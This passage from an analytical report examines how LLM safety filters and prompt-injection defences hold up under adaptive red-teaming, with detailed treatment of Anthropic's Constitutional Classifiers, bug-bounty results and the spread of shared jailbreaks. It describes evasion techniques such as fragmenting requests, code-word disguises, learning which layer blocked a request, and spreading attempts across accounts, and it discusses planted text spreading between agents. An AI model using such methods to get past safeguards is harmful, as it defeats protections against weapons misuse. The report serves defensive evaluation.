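Two other defences relied on secrecy. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, something it read probably caused the action, because the user's request was present in only one of them. Against an agent running on Meta's Llama 3.3, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded in 76% of scenarios, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded in 95%. Keeping MELON secret therefore helped a little, but the defence was still weak.

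Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the same defences. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the automated attacker had one run. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated attacker.

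Most of the contestants' individual submissions failed. Against Protect AI, 8% succeeded when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, and 0.0% when it ran on GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues say that contestants beat every challenge, so a figure of 0.0% may come from rounding or a stricter way of counting. A defence can therefore stop more than nine submissions in ten and still be beaten in every scenario, which makes a success rate hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or targets.

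### Filters in working systems

Many of the 12 defences were research prototypes, but similar tests have also beaten more complete systems. In 2025, FAR.AI tested a pipeline of filters built from openly available models. An existing attack never succeeded, but one tailored to the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, and one prepared without access to it succeeded 33% of the time. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that an automated method had found universal jailbreaks for classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed, using hundreds of thousands of queries against each. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, although FAR.AI's fixed collection of attacks had produced none.

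Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, hired outside experts to attack the model by hand, and spent several weeks fixing the weaknesses found, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's testers had already found a jailbreak for the previous model that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI gave them. Adaptive testing before release lets developers fix some weaknesses, but later attackers may find others.

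### How developers test their own filters

Some developers of new filters now test them against adaptive attacks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, describe a filter that asks a language model to grade a prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 9. Instead of using the digit that the model writes, it averages all ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gives each. It obtains a grade for harmlessness in the same way and combines the two:

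score = ½ × harmfulness grade + ½ × (9 − harmlessness grade).

A prompt graded 7 for harmfulness and 3 for harmlessness would score 6.5. Using both grades is meant to make the score more stable, since the model may be biased when it answers only one question. The developers report strong robustness to adaptive attacks and few false alarms. The attacker they describe can revise a request after seeing the model's answers, but only for a set number of rounds.

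Whether it is fair to limit the attacker's steps depends on what the test is for. Athalye and colleagues say it isn't meaningful to restrict an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps, and that a defence which takes ten times as long to break is no more robust. This makes sense for a classifier that attackers can download. But a company that runs its own filter can count attempts and close accounts, so a tenfold increase in the attacker's effort is a real gain if the company enforces the limit that the test assumed.

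Researchers still test other new filters mainly against attacks that weren't designed to fool them. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks the probabilities a model gives to possible first words of its answer. The filter blocks a prompt if these resemble the probabilities for known harmful requests. The paper's main tests used four attacks optimised against the model and one with fixed templates. These tests are still relevant, because an attack that changes how the model begins its answer also changes the probabilities the filter checks. But they have the same weakness as Xin and colleagues' test, since none of the five attacks was designed to fool the filter.

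Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defence by hand, since they know best where it might be weak. They also ask researchers to publish the code and make the defence easy for others to attack. The second request seems more important, because a team that wants to publish a working defence has little reason to keep looking for weaknesses once its own attacks fail.

### What adaptive tests overstate and understate

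Adaptive tests usually give the attacker advantages that a criminal wouldn't have. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker saw the filters' confidence scores and could fail hundreds of times without losing its account. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and notes that OpenAI would probably have closed ordinary accounts after repeated flags. The institute's method also took months to develop, and few amateurs could reproduce it, since a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to do so even with the institute's help.

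Some tests also count successes that would be of little use to an attacker. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, they counted an attack as successful if the model produced a particular phrase. This is a reasonable way to measure whether planted text can control a model, but it doesn't measure whether a jailbroken model would give correct instructions for a complicated task.

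Nasr and colleagues didn't test systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so in most of the study's scenarios, attacks on these systems would have been bound to fail. The defeat of all 12 defences in the study therefore doesn't mean that attackers can defeat every defence against prompt injection. However, systems that plan first can do fewer kinds of task, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

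In other ways, the tests understate the danger. When an attack fails, the testers may have stopped too early or lacked the right idea. As Nasr and colleagues put it, the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They ran their program once per scenario and believe that more runs would have raised its success rate against GPT-5 Mini, one of the more resistant models. They also noticed no completely new strategies among its attacks, so a more inventive attacker might do better. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest attacks, and attackers can now use much stronger models.

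### Hiding which layer blocked a request

If a system reveals which of its safeguards stopped a request, the attacker can work on them one at a time. Suppose a hypothetical system has three layers, each of which independently lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs a million attempts on average. One who learns which layer stopped it, and can keep what already works against the others, needs about 300. Real layers are harder to attack one at a time, because a change that gets past one may set off another, but the advantage can still be large.

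The fix is to give the same response whichever layer blocked the request. This takes more than a standard message, because timing can also reveal the layer. An input filter blocks a request almost at once, while an output filter may cut off the answer halfway through. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests counted the early blocks, so this information was visible from outside. A company could delay early blocks to disguise them, but honest users would then wait longer for a refusal.

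Honest users also have a reason to want to know what happened, since someone whose harmless question set off a filter may be able to reword it or complain. A company can tell them that it declined the request and offer a way to appeal without naming the layer, though this is less helpful than the notices that Claude Fable 5 gives. Testers should assume that attackers will eventually learn how the system works, so they should know which layer declined a request even if users don't.

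### Training on the attacks that testers find

Developers can do adversarial training with the attacks that testers find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that with some methods, a few examples are enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They were replying to Google, which had argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. If they are right, companies have little excuse for not fixing reported jailbreaks.

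Blocking one class of attack doesn't make a filter robust to the next. Athalye and colleagues tested an image classifier whose developers had trained it on a fairly weak attack and added another defence. Its accuracy was 80% under that attack but only 30% under a stronger one. Adversarial training alone, with a stronger attack, had given about 50%. Tramèr and colleagues later found several more combined defences that were weaker than adversarial training alone. The quality of the attacks used in training can therefore matter more than the number of defences a developer adds.

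According to Nasr and colleagues, adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Testers therefore have to attack a filter again each time developers retrain it. Developers can keep some kinds of attack out of the training data to test whether the filter also stops attacks it wasn't trained on. They also have to remeasure the false alarm rate after each retraining, since a filter can learn to stop an attack by blocking harmless content that resembles it.

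### When a second filter helps

OpenAI writes that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse, and so it combines several. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same requests. For two filters A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If B misses half of what A misses, 5% get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second filter adds nothing. A company therefore can't calculate the combined miss rate from two separate tests. It has to run the same attacks through both filters.

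The overlap between the filters' errors also affects false alarms. If two filters each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless messages and either can block a message, together they block about 1% of harmless messages if their errors are independent and 0.5% if their errors coincide. Independent errors help the system catch attacks but make it more annoying for honest users.

Filters built in the same way are likely to share weaknesses. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues studied were small language models trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. They report that their attacks got through even combinations of several safeguards. Athalye and colleagues likewise note that a combination of defences for image classifiers is usually not much stronger than the best defence in it.

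Even if two filters make independent errors and both miss only 1% of a random sample of attacks, an adaptive attacker can succeed more often by searching for attacks in that 1% and reusing them. A second filter seems most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first, such as the answer, the model's activations or the account's previous failures.

### Repeated attempts and the traces they leave

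If each attempt has a chance p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a filter stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success. If the filter flags each failure, the attacker's account soon looks very different from an ordinary one.

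If the company suspends an account at its fifth flag, the attacker has only five attempts and a 4.9% chance that at least one of them works. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 harmless messages a month, with a false alarm rate of 0.05%, would get one flag every two months on average and would have about a 0.02% chance of getting five or more in a month. The rule makes the attack far less likely to succeed, even if the company doesn't improve the filter.

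The same rule would probably close the account of an honest security researcher who sent 100 harmless cybersecurity prompts, because Kramár and colleagues' probe would flag about seven of them. A company needs to look at what the flagged messages have in common, and a person should review the case before the company closes an account. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses patterns of misuse across accounts to tell malicious activity from legitimate security research.

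An attacker can also spread the attempts over many accounts. At five attempts each, 300 attempts would take 60 accounts. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across all traffic, because improving a classifier that judges one interaction at a time may not stop the institute's method. Many slightly different versions of the same message could reveal a search even if no account sends more than a few. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed specific measures against the method.

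This kind of monitoring can't detect attempts made elsewhere. FAR.AI's 33% success rate without access to the target suggests that an attacker can prepare an attack using a copy or a similar system and then try it on the real one only a few times.

Privacy also limits what an AI company can see. Many businesses don't want it to store and compare their employees' messages. OpenAI says it is working with such customers on ways to detect misuse without exposing their data, and on safety controls the customers could run themselves. If neither the AI company nor the customer compares messages over time, an employee could fail to get past the filter 99 times without anyone noticing.

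## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under long red-teaming

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of attacks on a company's own filters. It covers two generations of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that learn from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Cunningham and colleagues replaced most of the design a year later, after testers had found ways around it.

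### From a written list to a trained filter

Anthropic calls the list a constitution and writes it in ordinary language. For a filter against chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. The permitted categories also include harmful subjects from other domains, such as counterfeiting money, because this filter should detect only chemical weapons content and leave the main model to refuse other harmful requests.

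A language model without refusal training then writes requests for every category on the list, followed by harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Software multiplies these training examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers also add harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real attacks.

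Including the examples generated from the permitted half of the list improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, even though those examples contain no attacks. They help because a filter that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid blocking students, and a high threshold makes it miss more attacks.

### Stopping an answer midway

The first generation used separate input and output classifiers. The input classifier blocked dangerous requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model, whatever the code was for. The output classifier estimated, after each token, how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

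Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has a single label for the whole answer, while the classifier needs a prediction at every token. Sharma and colleagues added up the errors at all tokens. If s₁ to sₜ are the scores so far, the prediction at token t gradually changed during training from the latest score, sₜ, to the highest score so far:

prediction at token t = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ).

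Scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 would therefore become predictions of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. One false spike in a harmless answer then counts as an error until the answer ends. This matches what happens to the user, because the system can't resume an answer it has stopped.

When the output classifier stops an answer partway through, the user may already have read something dangerous. To check this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to attack prompts and cut each one where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged 117 of the shortened answers to be harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts.

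The software around a classifier can also fail. During one test, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered, and one of their reports looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found the error.

### Two months of attacks on a prototype

Anthropic first tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. They had to find one technique that would make Claude answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report after learning which answers had passed.

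An automated grader scored each answer against the key points that a model without safeguards usually gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as that model's average answer. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had them for more than six. When passing required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had passing answers to more than five questions, and no participant had them for more than six across all their reports.

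The prototype withstood these attacks partly by blocking harmless traffic. It refused about 44% of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which is too many for a commercial product. The test shows that a very strict filter can resist skilled attackers for two months, but it doesn't show that a usable filter can.

The best reports also seem to have exploited weaknesses in the grader more than they evaded the filter. Some participants reworded a question until the answer was no longer much use for a weapon, and others obtained very long answers that happened to contain many of the key points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that many of the passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the grader could fail an answer that would have helped an attacker.

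### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. Of 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The set of prompts was fixed, although some were designed to get around classifiers.

With the classifiers, the share of refused conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for harmless conversations about chemistry, where the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.5% of those in an easier test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness,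 so the small ones probably lacked the chemistry knowledge to avoid them.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Most of the increase came from processing inputs, which averaged about 19,300 tokens per sampled exchange, compared with about 600 for outputs.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

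Anthropic judged one of the four techniques to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because its inventor had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the technique considerably for some other questions. The other two entrants also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

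Any of the four methods would have worked equally well for an attacker who needed only those eight answers. Whether a technique is universal matters more when other people reuse it for new questions.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real service, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated them in response.

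### Why separate checks failed

Further tests showed that separate input and output classifiers shared a weakness. Suppose a customer asks the lemonade chatbot to refer to every ingredient by the name of a garden tool. The reply reveals the recipe to the customer, but the output classifier hasn't read the request, so it sees only a harmless note about a shed.

Attackers could also evade the input classifier by scattering fragments of a request through a long, harmless text and having the model reassemble them. Each fragment looked innocent, and if the model then disguised its answer, the output classifier had little to detect either.

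These disguises also made the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. By the earlier formula, the jailbreak tax was 56% and 34%. They were more worried by the difference between the two than reassured by the average, since the difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

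Anthropic addressed this by using its existing input classifier on the whole exchange, as an "exchange classifier". In the lemonade example, it would read both the instruction to rename the ingredients and the note about garden tools. It is also more likely to catch a request scattered in fragments, because the model often reassembles the fragments when it starts to answer. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute than the separate classifiers, mainly because a larger model now read the answers.

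Paid red-teamers attacked both designs with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The red-teamers found 13 of these in the separate classifiers in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts. The exchange classifier therefore had about half as many per attempt.

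The difference could be due to chance because the numbers are so small. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a one in five chance of two or fewer. The time needed for a complete success also favors the exchange classifier, but this comparison rests on even fewer cases. Four jailbreaks of the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, after a self-reported average of 27 hours of work. One jailbreak of the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours.

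### What a cascade saves

To reduce the computation needed, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of a small exchange classifier and a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags are checked by the larger one instead of being refused immediately.

If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the larger one costs c₂, and the small one passes on a share e of the traffic, the average cost is

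c₁ + e × c₂.

The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ set to 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half of what running the larger classifier on everything would use. The small classifier accounts for 77% of this total, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Overall, the new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from an updated larger classifier with more efficient software, which by itself used three times less compute. The cascade contributed the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 expected from the rough figures above.

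According to the formula, passing on less traffic could reduce compute by at most 23%, because the small classifier would still have to read everything. To save much more, Anthropic had to replace the small classifier with something that used almost no compute.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

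The probe is hard to train because it has to score an answer before the answer is complete. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Each answer has a single label, so ordinary training treats that paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe learns to give it a score halfway between, although the paragraph is harmless in both.

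Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They averaged the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not set off the alarm. They also gave more weight to errors where the averaged score was high. With z₁ to zₙ for these averages at successive points in the answer, the weight at point t is

e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ)).

For example, scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of under 1%, about 5% and about 95%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score almost without penalty, as long as it gives a high score when the harm appears. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the probe's worst false alarm, which is sensible because one alarm is enough to cut off the answer a user is receiving.

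In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, about 1.4% of attacks got past the best probe. With all three classifiers set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe did better than the small text classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than using either alone, and much better than combining the two text classifiers. The probe and the larger text classifier agreed less about which exchanges were most suspicious than the two text classifiers did, so combining them could correct more mistakes. This supports the idea that a second filter helps most when it relies on different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the same exchanges they tested on, which can inflate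 the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and text classifier.

In its summary of the research, Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its output. The 7,000 exchanges are weak evidence for this because they were a fixed collection rather than attacks adjusted to the probe, so red-teaming the finished system is a better test.

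### The finished system

In the finished system, a probe watches every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is

0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × text classifier's score.

In the formula for average computation, c₁ is now close to zero and e is 0.055, so the average is about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Multiplying it by the earlier factor of 5.4 gives the 40-fold reduction in the paper's abstract. That figure is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the finished system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

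The table compares the four systems, with costs scaled so that the separate classifiers equal 100. The last column gives the share of real traffic each system refused.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Cost | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
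| Probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline is the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from about 19 conversations and a different set of classifiers. Anthropic later rebuilt the older design and measured it on real traffic, where it refused 0.073%, so the more comparable drop is about a third. The finished system also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it, and its clearest advantage is that it uses little compute.

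There is reasonable but not strong evidence that the three newer designs are more robust than the separate classifiers. Together they had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all four designs were equally robust, a difference at least that large in favour of the newer ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The single vulnerability in the finished system is too little evidence to rank it above the exchange classifier or the cascade.

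The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made the red-teamers more effective. But Anthropic also stopped deducting attempts from a limited credit, which may have led participants to send more careless attempts. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts even if the filter were no better.

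Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the finished system, because no red-teamer found an attack that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, got answers to at least six of the eight. That seems to meet their general definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires only a majority.

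Participants in the paid programme also found no universal jailbreak, by the stricter standard, for the cascade of two text classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The finished system may be more robust, but the absence of a known universal jailbreak for it is a result from the same kind of programme.

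### What an hour of red-teaming measures

Anthropic estimated the number of hours in such a test by dividing time into short intervals and counting each one in which a participant sent at least one message. For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues chose the interval length so that the totals matched the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, which is why the figure in the paper's summary is "over 3,000". People may overstate their hours, particularly in a paid programme, although Anthropic told participants that payment for the survey didn't depend on their answers. For the finished system, the same method with five-minute intervals gave 1,736 hours.

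A test without successes can still limit how easy success is, as with FAR.AI's 1,000 failed combinations. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the low estimate of 3,242 hours for the prototype gives 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 1,080 hours of similar work on average. Ten people working full-time would put in that many hours in less than three weeks. For the finished system, the same calculation with 1,736 hours gives a minimum of about 580 hours.

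The weak point in this calculation is "similar work", because not all hours are equally useful. Active participants spent about 26 hours each on average testing the prototype, and about 11 in the public challenge. The only jailbreak that answered all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If some weaknesses appear only after one person has studied a system for that long, a hundred people who each stop after a day will miss them, regardless of their total hours.

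Rewards also affect who takes part and how hard they try. A top payment of $35,000 may attract many capable people, but an expert who could earn more elsewhere might not take part for a small chance of winning it. Sharma and colleagues note that participants in the first programme earned money as soon as an answer had half the detail of one from an unguarded model, so they had little reason to look for anything better.

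Automation makes human hours an even worse measure, because a program can make attempts unattended. UK AISI's automated attack on deployed classifiers used hundreds of thousands of queries, compared with 198,000 attempts by all the red-teamers of the finished system.

Red-teaming hours are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the system blocked harmless requests at the time. Red-teamers spent about 4,720 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, while the version in the public challenge failed after fewer than 3,700. The challenge drew different people and gave them quicker feedback, but another clear difference is that the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

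### Why Anthropic asks for a complete set of answers

During the public challenge, Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he was disappointed Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Anthropic's reason is that making a weapon takes many steps. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the company's safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass harm. Experts Anthropic consulted said that AI would mostly add to the danger by helping with long processes that require repeated questions, so the classifiers are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up. Sharma and colleagues add that people without expertise can't check the answers, so they need a method that gets reliable and detailed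 help at nearly every step.

They illustrate this with a simple model of a project with N steps, all of which must succeed. A would-be attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on their best red-teamer, they assume that a guarded model gives detailed answers 60% of the time and partial ones 40% of the time. The chance of completing one step is then

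0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77,

and the chance of completing the whole project is 0.77ᴺ, compared with 0.95ᴺ for an unguarded model. For ten steps, this is 7% compared with 60%. For 50 steps, the unguarded model gives a chance of about 8%, and the guarded one gives about 2 in a million.

The result depends heavily on assuming that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. Sharma and colleagues present the model as an illustration and note that real people can recover from a mistake by asking again. An attacker may also need help with only a few steps and find the rest in textbooks. If only one step requires the AI, the safeguards reduce the chance of success from 95% to 77%. This matters because such projects often have one or more bottleneck steps, according to Anthropic's report.

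Willison's objection is therefore strongest if one difficult answer could determine whether an attacker succeeds. The published results include partial successes. In the first programme, the hardest question got a passing answer in only four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. If the four reports solved the step that attackers find hardest, those four could matter more than all the others. Sharma and colleagues recommend testing with questions that real attackers would need answered, but outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic has done this, because it keeps some of its questions and the details of the threats secret to avoid helping attackers.

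### Who runs the tests and what they cover

Anthropic tested these classifiers only on questions about weapons of mass harm. In May 2025, when it first used them to protect a public model, Claude Opus 4, they covered only biological weapons. The narrow scope spares most users false alarms and lets the company concentrate on the harms it considers worst. But the results may not apply to subjects where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart, such as cybersecurity, for which Anthropic introduced classifiers in 2026.

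The company also chose the questions, the participants, the grader and the standard for success. It had good reasons to run the tests itself, since outsiders couldn't have attacked an unreleased filter without its help. It also published some results that made its systems look worse. Still, small choices can change the outcome. In the public challenge, the automated grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for one question. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that a better grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

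The current reward programme is still harder for outsiders to check. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), it pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets answers to a set of biological questions, and Anthropic alone decides what qualifies. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and need permission to reveal the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. This secrecy keeps working attacks away from people who would misuse them, but the public learns how often the filters fail only when Anthropic chooses to publish the results.

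## How bypass prompts spread and how fast filters are repaired

The harm a jailbreak can do depends on how hard it is to find and on how many people copy it before the company repairs its filter.

A memetic prompt spreads because people or AI agents copy it and pass it on. The term describes how an attack spreads, not which weakness it uses, so a disguised request and a piece of fiction can both be memetic. Researchers don't seem to use the term in a fixed sense. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, "mind virus", as an idea or goal that spreads between AI agents because each agent that adopts it passes it on. That definition doesn't cover people who share jailbreaks. They copy a prompt because it is useful or amusing, and the prompt doesn't need to contain an instruction to share it.

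### What people shared in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts from the first year after ChatGPT's release. They searched 14 sources, including Reddit forums, groups on the chat service Discord and websites for sharing prompts. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the users' own tags.

At least 803 accounts posted these jailbreaks, and 79% of those accounts did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks in about eight months.

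Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording, which they call "communities". About nine in ten were small. On average, two accounts posted the prompts in a small family over 42 days, while 24 accounts posted those in a larger family over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work, which seems likely, but these figures measure how long people kept posting a prompt, not how long it worked.

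Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because its users asked each other not to post it in public, where companies might notice it. The Spokesman-Review article reports that in 2026 some people were also hoarding new jailbreaks to use them before anyone closed the loophole. Public collections probably contain too few of these prompts.

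Collections of jailbreak prompts also contain many that aren't universal. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) checked 2,674 prompts from Shen and colleagues' data and confirmed only about a third as universal, meaning that a user could combine the prompt with any harmful request. Many of the others were long role-playing stories written to get one kind of explicit content.

### How long a shared jailbreak works

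Shen and colleagues tested shared jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They used 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from the rest, with 390 questions that the model was not supposed to answer under OpenAI's rules. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question instead of refusing or just describing the subject.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Other prompts, average | Other prompts, best prompt |
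|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The shared prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them later stopped working. Without a jailbreak, the November version answered 41.6% of the questions, many of which asked for things like legal or financial advice. The average jailbreak got fewer answers than asking directly. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the old prompts, so it was presumably reacting to the jailbreak's wording rather than to the question. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

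The safeguard was easy to get around. Shen and colleagues raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7% by changing up to a tenth of its words. Less popular prompts also kept working better, possibly because OpenAI had concentrated on the famous ones. But the test included more than twice as many less popular prompts, so at least one of them was more likely to keep working by chance.

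Evidence from later years is less complete. *PrompTrend* (2025) collected jailbreaks from online communities and found that 42.9% appeared first on Discord. Prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. These rates are far below those of 2023, but the studies used different prompts and models, so the drop may not reflect better defenses alone. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI could still build hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini from publicly known techniques.

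Some sharing happens offline. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking. They also warn that people who find jailbreaks could sell them on a black market, but give no figures for sales or prices.

### Text that passes between AI agents

A planted text can also spread without any person copying it, if it leads an AI agent to include it in messages or files that other agents read. Laboratory studies such as *Prompt Infection* (2024) have shown this in groups of connected agents.

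Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new infections that one infected person causes. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to groups of similar agents:

R = contacts per infected agent × chance that a contact adopts the text and passes it on.

Contacts here are the other agents that an infected agent reaches before someone cleans it up or shuts it down. If R is above 1, the text tends to spread to more and more agents. If R is below 1, it dies out. A filter that reads messages between agents adds a third factor, its miss rate:

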